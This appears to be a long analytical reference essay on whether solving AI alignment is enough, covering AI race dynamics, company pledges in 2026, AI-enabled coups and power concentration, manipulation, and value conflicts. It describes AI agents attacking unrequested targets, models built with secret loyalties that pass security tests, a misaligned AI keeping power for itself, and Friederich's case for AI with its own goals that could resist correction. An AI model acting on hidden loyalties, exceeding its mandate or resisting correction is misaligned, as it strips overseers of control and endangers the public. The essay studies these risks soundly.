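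Industries have sometimes regulated themselves, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compared the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, with Responsible Care, a programme run by the chemical industry. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One likely reason is that a government regulator monitors it and can impose serious penalties.

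They wanted companies to reveal more about their intentions and actions. This need not contradict the 2013 model, in which Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities increases the danger. A company that learns only that its rival is close has a reason to hurry, but if it also learns that the rival is careful, it can take more care itself.

Askell and colleagues also doubted whether the race is always as harsh as the model assumes. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and they often do better. AI development may have no finish line, and companies that expect to deal with each other repeatedly have reasons to keep their word. Very fast progress would weaken those reasons by making the contest more like a one-time game. They described their paper as analyzing the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least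 a moderate advantage.

### Pledges and pacing in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is almost exactly how the leader behaves in the 2013 model, taking precautions only as far as its lead allows. It is one decision by one company, but it shows that a promise to be careful regardless of what rivals do was hard to keep.

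Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), asking everyone to slow down together. He borrowed the title phrase from *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published in July. He wrote that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He argued that companies should keep training models but take enough time to align them, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

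Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed immediately to giving evaluators this access, but not to slowing down alone. Amodei presented coordination as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead.

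The 2013 model helps explain why the evaluators came first. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, as before, a commitment by both teams to complete safety would raise the leader's expected gain from 0.5 to 1 and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.6. But once the leader is completely safe, the follower can cheat, win with a safety level just under 0.8, and get 0.8 instead of 0.6. The agreement would therefore collapse unless the leader could check what the follower was doing. Evaluators inside a company can help with this by reporting on its precautions without publishing its capabilities.

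Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would adopt the evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk also backed Amodei but said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while calling for restraint.

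Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Amodei, who was proposing to set the pace, runs the leading company. In the model, the leader gains more than the follower from an agreement that leaves everyone's position unchanged, which gives some support to Karpf's suspicion. This is a reason for someone other than the leader to write the agreement, though it doesn't make the agreement a bad one. Amodei accepted that some useful forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support.

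By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with six technology companies, had advocated similar steps. He proposed legislation that would include testing and auditing, evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without people), and a slower pace at the frontier. Work with evaluators, which slows a company little, was already under way, while limits on speed were still a proposal.

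Amodei also described a force that the 2013 model leaves out, which is that responsible practices can help a company recruit. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. If precautions attract talented staff, they are less of a competitive disadvantage than they seem, and some may be a net advantage. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But he admitted that this strategy works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that even its own practices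 are far from adequate.

This evidence tests only indirectly the claim that racing would continue after alignment was solved, because companies did not have a solution in 2026. Amodei wanted extra time partly to find one. A company that will not promise to stop for missing safeguards when a rival is close might not wait for a slow but reliable method either. But a known method would give evaluators and regulators something definite to require, and Dafoe had listed agreement about what compliance means as one of the conditions for cooperation.

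Governments were less receptive than companies. According to Alberto Romero's newsletter post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei gave China some grounds for this. He wanted to cooperate with it on safety while keeping American export controls on advanced chips, and *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reported that he thought a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. Export controls widen the lead, which in the model lets the leader be more careful, but they may also increase enmity. At *e* = 1 the follower gets nothing whether or not the leader is careful, so it has no reason to accept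 an agreement that keeps it in second place.

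## August 2018: concentration of power in those who control AI

A race to build powerful AI may end with one winner, and that winner may be as dangerous as the race. In the August 2018 version of his agenda, Dafoe named four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and tyranny came first:

- robust totalitarianism, in which lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and pervasive sensors shift power from the public to elites, and especially to leaders
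- war between great powers, possibly nuclear
- broadly superhuman AI that is "not fully aligned with human values", leading to extinction or another permanent loss
- value erosion, in which competition repeatedly forces people to give up what they care about in order to keep up

Only the third involves AI with the wrong aims. The other three could happen while every system tries to do what its operator wants, so they would remain even if alignment were solved, whether as a method or in practice. Unlike war and value erosion, totalitarianism requires only one powerful actor.

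The categories overlap a little. Dafoe wrote about alignment with human values, which is broader than Christiano's alignment with an operator, so a superhuman AI that faithfully serves a tyrant might belong under the third heading as well as the first.

### The people a dictator needs

A dictator needs informers to find his opponents, officials to carry out his orders, soldiers to put down protests and workers to pay for it all. Any of them can refuse, lie to him or change sides. The technologies on Dafoe's list would make each of these groups less necessary.

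Dafoe thought that surveillance could replace informers, because people's searches, emails, phone locations and faces on camera might soon reveal what they do, what they intend and whom they know. He expected this to first shift power towards whoever can use the information, most likely governments.

A dictator has trouble telling loyal officials from frightened ones, because both praise him. A machine that could reliably detect insincerity would let him dismiss the doubters before they found each other. Persuasion could also reduce the number of doubters. In his 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that much of the money for advertising research goes into working out how to persuade particular individuals, and a state could use the same methods for propaganda.

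Soldiers matter most because they are often the last people who can stop a dictator. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that many authoritarian governments fell because the army would not fire on citizens. Autonomous weapons could let a ruler use force without his officers' consent.

Dafoe listed control over wealth among the main influences on whether a government is liberal and democratic, and he expected labour's share of income to keep shrinking as AI approaches human ability. A ruler whose revenue comes from machines has less to fear from strikes and less reason to bargain with taxpayers.

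Replacing many people with copies of one AI model also gives an illegal order fewer chances to fail. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a ruler needs ten garrison commanders to obey such an order, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. All ten will obey only about 11% of the time. If ten copies of one AI model command the garrisons, they will probably all obey or all refuse. The order then has an 80% chance of success even if the model is as likely to refuse as a human commander, and nearly 100% if it reliably does what its operator wants. The real difference is smaller because human commanders talk to each other, so their decisions are not independent.

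### Tools for citizens

The same technologies could strengthen the public. Dafoe suggested that AI advisers could make it easier for citizens to take part in politics, and that software could find supporters of a neglected cause on social media and unite them. People could also make more complicated political promises. For example, an American voter might agree to back a third-party candidate if 40% of the electorate did the same. Trusted lie detectors might make politicians more sincere, but might also make them better at deceiving themselves.

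Even surveillance could have democratic uses. People can use cameras and records to hold officials to account, and cryptography might let the police search data for evidence of a crime without seeing the rest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that better surveillance could help expose a group plotting a coup.

Whether AI tools that help citizens can balance those that help rulers depends partly on when each arrives. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that universal surveillance and robotic repression could be achieved with the AI of 2018, given more data, sensors and computing power. He thought a good personal adviser might require something close to AGI, so rulers might get their tools first. Chatbots have since narrowed the gap, because anyone with access to one can ask it to explain a law or draft a petition.

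The balance also depends on whom the assistant serves. Dafoe used "aligned" to describe personal assistants that serve the citizen, but a government that can decide which assistants people may use can require them to serve the government instead. Solving technical alignment would make either kind possible, and which kind people get would depend on politics.

### Could it last forever?

Past dictatorships ended when rulers died, allies defected, economies failed or foreign armies arrived. An AI-enabled dictatorship would be "robust" only if AI removed most of these threats.

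A regime can hardly ensure that its human supporters never defect, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI supporters. A regime can keep a copy of a model unchanged, while a general may develop doubts over time. Advanced AI might also let people make binding commitments that last indefinitely, which would help a ruler control his successors.

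The ruler's death is a harder problem, and the proposed solutions, such as greatly extending his life or copying his mind into a computer, are speculative. Even with loyal machines, a tyranny in one country could fall to a stronger neighbour or decay beside a richer one, so permanent rule probably requires control of the world, or rivals content to leave the regime alone. The argument that AI makes repression cheaper and more reliable is therefore stronger than the argument that it makes repression permanent. Dafoe treated global totalitarianism as the extreme case when he returned to the subject in 2020.

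Remedies for the other catastrophes might also make this one more likely. Dafoe wrote that protection against misaligned AI and other extreme dangers may require central control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and the power to shut them down. He hoped that several cooperating powers could achieve the same safety but was not sure, so he wanted to know which arrangements would interfere least with people's freedom. Any such authority would need protection against "totalitarian capture", and the known methods include free elections, independent courts and the division of power. Many of these work only if officials are willing to refuse illegal orders, and obedient AI could remove that protection.

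### Malevolent leaders

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argued that malevolent people, meaning those with high levels of Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy or sadism, are especially dangerous in power. Its main examples were Hitler, Mao and Stalin. Such people may be more likely than others to become leaders, since narcissism and Machiavellianism often involve an obsession with power or fame.

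In their worst case, alignment succeeds. They asked readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with aligned AGI and a technology that copied his mind into a computer, making him immortal. He could rule permanently, with nobody left to restrain his sadism. They also thought malevolent leaders would make misalignment more likely, because such people take more risks and might ignore warning signs.

Althaus and Baumann acknowledged that political instability or extreme ideologies may explain the atrocities better than personality does, and that historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm. They called the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broad risks, such as war and the decline of institutions, fairly weak, and were only somewhat confident of the link.

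Their main proposed remedy is a test of character that candidates can't cheat, perhaps one that relies on reports from former colleagues instead of the candidate's own answers. Such a test is hard to develop because the most dangerous people are good at hiding their character, while much of the research on psychopaths studies prisoners, who were caught. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* rates the problem "sometimes recommended", partly because 80,000 Hours knows of fewer high-impact opportunities to work on it than on its top priorities.

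The argument about the personality of those who control AI depends on the argument about institutions. A sadist who needs a parliament, an army and a tax office to rule can do only what enough of their members will accept. If AI lets him rule without them, his character matters more, and an AI that tries to do what he wants will carry out his cruelty more exactly than reluctant officials would.

### When the developer is in charge

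The person who controls AI might run a company instead of a country. Dafoe opened his agenda by imagining a leading laboratory that realises it could, within 6 to 24 months, build AI with superhuman skills such as lie detection, persuasion and cyber-operations. Its managers would have to decide who may use these abilities, and for what.

OpenAI had addressed this in its 2018 Charter. It promised to use any influence it gained over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It said that its primary duty was to humanity, and that it would try to minimise the conflicts of interest that might arise from its expected need for substantial resources. The Charter is an early acknowledgement by a developer that safe AGI could still be dangerous in the hands of its owner, but it doesn't settle who decides when a concentration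 of power is undue, or what happens if OpenAI's own leaders are responsible for it.

In 2020 Dafoe asked how the developer of a superintelligence should institutionalise control over it and share its benefits, and called this the problem of "constitution design". The term fits because the developer, like a new state, would have to settle questions such as who may give orders, who may overrule them and how to remove someone who abuses the position. Technical alignment can make an AI follow the rules people choose, but it doesn't determine which rules they should choose.

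The problem has become more practical as companies use powerful systems internally before releasing them, or without releasing them at all. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a company could gain abilities associated with states, such as advanced cyberweapons and sophisticated intelligence analysis, without a state's democratic checks. The paper distinguishes a deliberate seizure of power from an unintentional one, in which a government comes to depend on a company's AI for critical operations. An unintentional seizure can happen without a malevolent or ambitious leader.

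### Which steps need obedient AI

Some of the argument does not depend on alignment. Face recognition and location tracking are narrow tools that already work well enough for a police state. Autonomous weapons have to be more reliable, because a dictator doesn't want them to fire on his own guards. AI that replaces officials would have to be the most reliable. Officials make many decisions that nobody checks, so the dictator would need systems that try to do what he wants when he isn't watching, which is very close to Christiano's definition of intent alignment.

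A dictator who can't trust his machines needs people to supervise them, and those people can refuse his orders. Solving alignment as a method would remove this restraint, so it would make the danger worse, not just leave it in place. The bad principal problem in crime has the same structure, except that a criminal with obedient AI still has to worry about the police, whom a dictator controls.

Failing to align AI would not reliably protect the public either. A dictator might wrongly trust his machines, and a misaligned AI would then rule his subjects in his place.

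### Should democracies want obedient AI?

In 2023 the philosopher Simon Friederich concluded that liberal democracies should not aim for AGI that is aligned with its operators. He used Bostrom's distinction between risks that come from a transition and risks that come from a lasting state of affairs. He argued that misaligned AI is mainly a risk of the transition, because the danger almost disappears once people know how to build intent-aligned systems and do so. Aligned AI, in his view, remains dangerous for as long as it exists, because a good operator may become corrupt or a worse one may take over. He thought somebody would almost certainly abuse it eventually.

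If the chance of a permanent tyranny arising were 1% every year, the cumulative chance would be about 63% over a century and 95% over three. The 1% is invented, but the example shows why a small, lasting risk can be worse than a larger one that passes. The argument is weaker if institutions improve and the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough, because the total can then stay low forever.

Friederich considered several ways to keep obedient AI and reduce the danger. Several operators might restrain each other, but he doubted that the balance would be stable. A ban on AGI would be difficult to define and enforce, and foreign developers could ignore it. Democracies could let only elected leaders use the AI and set rules for its use, but the AI would still obey a leader who broke them. He compared this to an army that puts its leader's wishes above the law.

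He preferred AI that resists any individual's attempt to take it over. It would belong to society across generations, as universities and constitutional courts do, and it would have some goals of its own. People would live alongside it in what he called symbiosis. He also saw strong reasons not to build obedient AI first and change it later, because copies might spread quickly and the people in control would not want to give it up.

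This challenges both halves of the slogan. Friederich doubted that intent alignment is necessary for a good outcome. He accepted that people who use "alignment" more broadly might call his symbiotic AI aligned. In this reference's terms, he wanted alignment solved for humanity without alignment solved in practice.

The best reply is that an AI able to resist a tyrant can also resist correction. If engineers make a small mistake in the values of an obedient system, they can retrain it. A system with independent goals might treat the same repair as an attempted takeover. Safety researchers call openness to such repairs corrigibility, and Dafoe had listed it among the aims of their field. Someone would also have to choose the goals and make sure the AI learned them, which is at least as hard as teaching it to obey. Friederich admitted that hurrying to build such a system would be very dangerous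 if misalignment is the larger risk, and he later thought that AGI development may have to slow radically.

A narrower option keeps much of what he wanted. An AI could refuse to help anyone seize power without having broad aims of its own or resisting when people switch it off or retrain it, like a soldier who won't fire on a crowd but doesn't mutiny. This restores part of the check that a dictator hoped to escape, and because copies of one model tend to act alike, all of them might refuse together. But whoever can retrain the AI to correct its mistakes can also remove its objections, so a democracy would still have to control who may retrain it.

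### AI-enabled coups

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) developed the 2018 argument in more detail, describing three ways a few people, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a state, including an established democracy.

In the first scenario, a head of government or a military leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him. This applies Dafoe's mechanism to taking power as well as keeping it. In the second, the leaders of an AI project build in a secret loyalty to themselves. Military robots could pass every security test, go into service and then carry out a coup. In the third, a small group gets exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion or hacking, and uses them to gain power until a coup is possible.

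Solving alignment would not prevent the first and third in practice, because in both the AI does what its operator wants. Secret loyalties, however, are a deliberate form of misalignment. If an army operates robots that secretly serve their manufacturer, the robots are not aligned with the army. Methods for detecting a model's real goals would help expose such loyalties. Alignment research therefore makes this kind of coup harder, but makes it easier for leaders to rely on machines in the other two.

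Davidson and his co-authors were also more specific than Dafoe about safeguards. They wanted developers to write and enforce rules against using AI for coups, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced AI with several groups. They wanted governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Buying from several suppliers addresses the problem of the ten garrisons, because different companies' models are less likely to share the same hidden fault or loyalty.

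Wider access to the strongest models raises Bostrom's difficulty with openness again, because it also helps criminals and spies. Sharing the models with a few institutions that can monitor each other, such as courts, legislatures and allied governments, would avoid some of this problem.

A commenter on the *AI-enabled coups* post on LessWrong pointed out another link between the two dangers. People who attempt such a coup have to trust the AI to seize power for them and can't easily use other people to control it, so a misaligned system could much more easily keep the power for itself. If it handed the power to the plotters, that would be evidence that alignment had worked.

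### What developers promise

According to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization*, OpenAI warned in its April 2026 principles that superintelligence could concentrate power in a small group of companies, and it pledged to make the technology widely available. Wide access helps against the third kind of coup, but it does little to stop a president from replacing his generals. Access is also incomplete if the company keeps a stronger model for itself.

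According to a comparison published by index.vn, the new principles are vaguer than the Charter. In 2018 OpenAI mostly made commitments about its own conduct, while in 2026 it more often made suggestions for the whole industry, such as making decisions about AI democratically rather than leaving them to a few laboratories.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to think and behave. One of its absolute prohibitions is on helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and it wants Claude to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. This rule puts the narrower option into practice in the model itself, and it restores the protection that Dafoe feared autonomous weapons would remove.

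The rule covers only Anthropic's mainline models, and the company says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. The rule also depends on Claude recognising a coup, and the hackers of 2025 disguised their purpose from Claude. Anthropic's staff could train a version without the rule. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit independent evaluators, who could make such a version harder to hide if their access includes the models that a company keeps for its own use.

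## December 2018–2020: mistaken, manipulated or disagreeing people behind obedient AI

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, worried that obedient AI could be dangerous even when its operators mean well, and not only when it gives a dictator or a criminal what he wants. In December 2018, he described in a short post on a forum for safety researchers two ways people's values could go wrong even if their AI was aligned with them. The AI might damage those values by accident, or other people might use their own AI to damage those values on purpose. In February 2019, he added that people may have to answer hard moral questions and could make irreversible mistakes.

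### Human values in unfamiliar situations

Dai started from the fact that a machine learning system can work well on the kind of data it was trained on and fail when the data changes. It can also fail on inputs designed to fool it, such as an altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. He came to suspect that people judge sensibly within a small range of situations and badly almost everywhere else.

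Aligned AI could push people out of that range quickly. Suppose a man asks his assistant for a game he will enjoy more than his current one. The assistant tests thousands of versions and keeps whatever holds his interest. A year later he plays for 14 hours a day, has stopped seeing his children, and says truthfully that he has never enjoyed anything so much. Nobody deceived him. The assistant found a weak point in his judgement by searching for what he wanted most. Dai mentioned addictive games like this, and also people suddenly gaining more power than their moral development has prepared them for. He thought an AI sincerely trying to help might even produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

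He accepted that people would invent new addictions without AI, but he expected AI to speed up such inventions more than it sped up people's understanding of how to handle them.

One reader asked how anyone could be wrong about their own values, since if the man prefers the game, that is what he values. Dai had no formal answer, but he thought some values were more arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned in childhood, or can justify philosophically, seemed to him less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain, and he thought reactions to very alien situations were more like the second kind. Someone who doesn't share this intuition has no reason to call the man's new life a mistake, though the man himself would probably have called it one a year earlier.

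Shah, whose view of alignment was close to Christiano's, thought the comparison between people and machine learning systems was weaker than it seems. People can reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth, and their reasoning has worked in conditions far from those in which they evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to their training data. Dai replied that instinct and reasoning can check each other, but not when both err in the same direction. He suggested that cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism show people exploiting this weakness in others, and he doubted that the check would hold against something much better at finding such weaknesses. Another reader trusted instinct more than reflection, since a grand theory of society can lead people to endorse a massacre they would instinctively reject.

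### Manipulation by other people's AI

Dai's other danger is manipulation, which arises when AI systems serve different owners. He thought it would be easier than defence because it has a clear measure of success. An AI can check whether its target has accepted a belief and adjust its next attempt. A defending AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information or honest argument, and nobody knows how to test for that. The 2026 experiments in which AI out-persuaded expert humans fit the first half of this argument, but they did not test whether a second AI could protect the listener.

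A religious movement could have an AI write to a student every evening and learn from her answers which messages make her more devout. Even if her own assistant is loyal to her, she may be curious about religion and want to hear the arguments. Blocking the messages would then overrule her, but letting them through might change who she is. Once she is a believer, she may tell the assistant to stop warning her, and an assistant that tries to do what she wants has good reason to obey.

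She could cut off all contact with outsiders, but Dai pointed out that this would harm her moral development. The leader of the movement, by contrast, is certain of his values, so he can have his AI block any message that might change them. This kind of competition favours people with simple, fixed values over people who are unsure what is right. Dai added that if rival AI systems eventually merged or struck a bargain, the terms would probably reflect the balance of power before the deal, which would again favour the people who were certain.

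Shah saw this as one example of a more general problem, that AI systems aligned with different people can compete destructively, and he hoped that policy could change the incentives. Dai wanted technical work as well. One idea was AI that can tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Another was a design that could undo the damage later by relying on a model of how the person would think in safe conditions. Christiano agreed that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He supported work on the problem but thought his own time was better spent on intent alignment.

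### A moral mistake that nobody can undo

Dai (2019) claimed in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that a good long-term future depends on getting many philosophical questions right, and that people find these questions hard. The digital workers that Bostrom worried about provide an example. Suppose a government asks an obedient AI whether such workers can suffer. The AI explains the main theories of consciousness and reports that experts disagree, making no mistakes and hiding nothing. A rival country is already using digital workers, so officials decide that the workers feel nothing and send self-copying factories to other star systems. If the officials are wrong, they have created an enormous amount of suffering, and nobody can call the factories back.

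*The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* lists five ways in which things might go right:

- People solve the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into AI.
- People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build AI that can do philosophy itself. Dai calls this solving metaphilosophy.
- AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or from simulations of people.
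- Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before anyone settles space, and people spend thousands or millions of years on these questions. This is known as the long reflection.
- AI obeys its users, and enough of them care about philosophy. Their AI keeps them safe and secures them a fair share of the universe until they find the answers.

Dai thought that competition and the difficulty of coordination made each of these hard to achieve. A commenter replied that claims that "there are only so many ways" usually reflect a lack of imagination. Dai answered that these were just the ways people had thought of, and that a problem is probably hard if people have looked for an easy solution for years and found only hard ones.

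Another commenter, William_S, asked whether people had to answer the questions to get "a pretty good future" or only to get the best possible one. He was willing to accept that people might lose a great deal of value by neglecting philosophy, but not that the future was doomed without it. The distinction matters for the slogan that alignment is not sufficient, because a future that is merely less good than it could have been is a weak example of AI going badly. The factories are a stronger example, because a philosophical mistake makes that future terrible. Dai conceded that people might get lucky and need little philosophy for a pretty good future, but he didn't want to rely on it.

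Shah was most optimistic about the fifth way, and thought it might "just work" if enough of the people overseeing AI cared about these questions. Dai asked whom the AI would obey. If companies compete for customers, their AI will have to do what customers ask, so the customers would need to be careful too. If it obeys the companies' overseers instead, the overseers gain great power, which can corrupt them. Shah agreed that this was a problem, but still hoped that overseers would hold most of the power and that governance would stop users from seriously harming everyone else.

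Dai also doubted that an obedient AI could always ask for guidance safely. In a fast-changing world, it would have to ask its users many unfamiliar questions, and the questions themselves might distort their values. Shah suggested that people and AI could first work out together how values become corrupted, and postpone the risky questions until they had done so.

Much of their disagreement was about whether AI would help with philosophy as much as with technology. Dai expected companies to invest more in technical than in philosophical ability because customers pay for it. He also thought that the obvious way to make AI better at philosophy, training it on the work of human philosophers, was risky. Shah guessed that AI might narrow the gap, because people are only just capable of philosophy and so leave more room for improvement, although he called his intuitions on this fragile and probably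 wrong. In *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a later interview from the research organisation Forethought, Dai and Forethought's Fin Moorhouse discussed whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence must lag dangerously behind its skill in coding, mathematics and science. The speed-up in AI development that Amodei described in 2026 is consistent with Dai's forecast about technology, but it doesn't settle whether he was right about philosophy.

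### When nobody needs to learn

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, proposed his own solution to the technical problem. He wanted engineers to stop giving machines fixed goals. Machines should instead aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from what people do. The last chapter, "Problem Solved?", considers what would still go wrong.

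Russell expected criminals and rogue states to evade any rules on safe design. He worried less that their plans would succeed than that they would lose control of badly designed systems. In the later bad principal argument, by contrast, the criminal's AI obeys him. The danger Russell feared would shrink if safe designs became cheap enough for criminals to use. Bostrom and others had proposed using beneficial superintelligent AI to find and destroy malicious systems. Russell found little reassurance in the idea of people sheltering while superintelligent machines fought each other, and preferred to begin with an international campaign against cybercrime.

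His other worry applies to machines that work as intended. Russell estimated that the 100 billion or so people who have ever lived spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, roughly ten years each. Each generation had to do this because written knowledge is useless until someone understands it. Machines that can use knowledge themselves would remove the practical reason to learn, and Russell thought the resulting decline in learning would be very hard to reverse. He illustrated this with E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a machine meets every human need. People understand it less and less, engineering turns into ritual, and when the machine decays nobody can repair it.

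This can happen without anyone choosing it. Suppose a student who spent seven years learning medicine would still be a worse doctor than a free program. If she skips the training, humanity's ability to manage without the program hardly changes, but if every student does the same, eventually nobody will be able to tell when the program is wrong. Russell called this a tragedy of the commons.

A well-designed machine might understand that people value their independence, and refuse to do everything for them. Russell agreed that it might, but expected short-sighted and lazy people to object. If they can switch to a more compliant machine, the one that refuses will lose customers, which is Dai's point about competition. If they can't switch, a machine decides how much they must do for themselves, like a parent who makes a child tie its own shoelaces. Russell doubted that the future would be quite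 like this, partly because people could turn the machine off, which children can't do to their parents.

He concluded that the solution "seems to be cultural, not technical". People would have to learn to value ability and independence over comfort, which he compared to a modern version of Sparta's military ethos. He recognised that this meant reshaping human preferences worldwide, perhaps with help from superintelligent machines. That remedy is uncomfortably close to what Dai feared, since AI that is good at making people want independence could also make them want something else.

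Russell supported this argument with reasoning about incentives and with fiction. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign spent minutes reviewing hours of Claude's work, which shows delegation rather than a loss of skill. They still caught some of its errors, which people with less expertise might have missed. In the 2025 laboratory trial, AI gave beginners no clear advantage on the core tasks, which suggests that people still had a reason to learn that kind of work. To test Russell's prediction properly, researchers would need to follow people for years and measure what those who rely on AI can do without it.

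The danger also affects alignment itself. An AI that accepts correction is safer only if someone can recognise its mistakes. People who have forgotten how their hospitals and power stations work could still give orders, but they would have to ask the AI whether the orders were sensible.

### Whose instructions, and whose values?

Dai and Russell mostly discussed what might go wrong with people's values. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, asked what AI should align with when people's values conflict. His *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes several things an AI could follow, including instructions, intentions, preferences and values.

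Suppose a landlord tells his AI to get rid of the tenants in flat four. An AI that follows the instruction literally might cut off their heating until they leave. One that follows his intention would begin a lawful eviction. One that follows his preferences might suggest a repayment plan, because he has always preferred steady rent to an empty flat. None of these approaches addresses whether evicting the tenants is fair, which is a question about values in which they also have a stake.

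*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), which builds on Gabriel's paper, argues that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical. It also notes that alignment research had mostly dealt with a single human operator. Understanding what one person wants may be an important step, but the landlord's AI could understand him perfectly and still treat his tenants badly.

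Gabriel looked for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept. Even if someone found the true morality and programmed it into machines, he argued, others would disagree with it, and whoever controlled the AI would be imposing their view. One way to find fair principles is to start from values that people already share, but he concluded that talk of such a consensus about AI "may be premature". Another uses the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, an imagined situation in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Someone who might turn out to be either a landlord or a tenant has reason to choose rules that both could accept. Gabriel thought people behind the veil might endorse some principles for a wide range of technologies, and others only for particular uses.

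One difficulty with this approach is that nobody is behind the veil, so someone has to work out what people there would choose, and may reach self-serving conclusions. A devout person might also object that her religious beliefs are the last thing she should set aside when choosing moral rules. Still, a principle that only one side could accept would fail the test, which would immediately rule out the dictator's use of AI.

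Gabriel was asking what would be fair, while Dai was asking whether people would reach the right answer. A fair procedure can produce a false answer, for example if everyone agrees that digital workers don't feel pain. Fairness would at least help when nobody knows the answer. People who didn't know which moral beliefs they held would have some reason to avoid irreversible decisions, in case their beliefs turned out to be the ones everyone else had rejected.

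### Leftover problems or part of alignment?

Under Christiano's original definition, an aligned AI can still make moral mistakes. But when Dai asked about an operator who is wrong about his own values, Christiano explained that by "wants" he meant an idealised version of what the person wants, which is hard to define. He thought it normal to say that an assistant had made a mistake in trying to help if it failed to mention a consideration that would completely change someone's mind. On this reading, the assistant in the first example ought to warn the man about the game. Dai objected that most listeners would misunderstand, because they take "want" in its ordinary sense.

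Christiano later explained on AXRP that an intent-aligned AI tries to do "what we want it to do", and contrasted it with a system working against humanity. The word "we" is also ambiguous. This does no harm when the alternative is an AI that wants to make paperclips, but it obscures Gabriel's question when landlords and tenants want different things.

Shah thought it would probably be easy to get a well-motivated AI to see that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they do. Dai answered that helping is much harder than seeing that one should, and asked how the AI would recognise a high-impact action before it knew what mattered. For example, creating a million digital workers is like installing software if they can't suffer, but may be among the worst things anyone has done if they can. An AI that doesn't know whether they can suffer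 can't identify the cautious choice by being well motivated, though it could postpone the decision if its operator allowed it to.

If alignment is solved as a method, all of these problems remain. If it is solved in practice, part of the first problem goes away on Christiano's idealised reading, because an assistant would warn its user about a harmful choice. The other problems would remain, because the religious movement's AI would still be aligned with the movement, each side in a housing dispute would have an AI working for it, and neither the officials nor their AI would know the answer to the question about digital workers.

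If alignment is solved for humanity, then by definition none of these problems should remain. But nobody could build such AI, or know that they had, without making progress on the questions that Dai and Gabriel raised, so the same problems become reasons why alignment is hard to solve. Russell's worry about dependence would return only if people replaced machines that refused to do everything for them with ones that would do more, in which case alignment for humanity would have been solved only temporarily.

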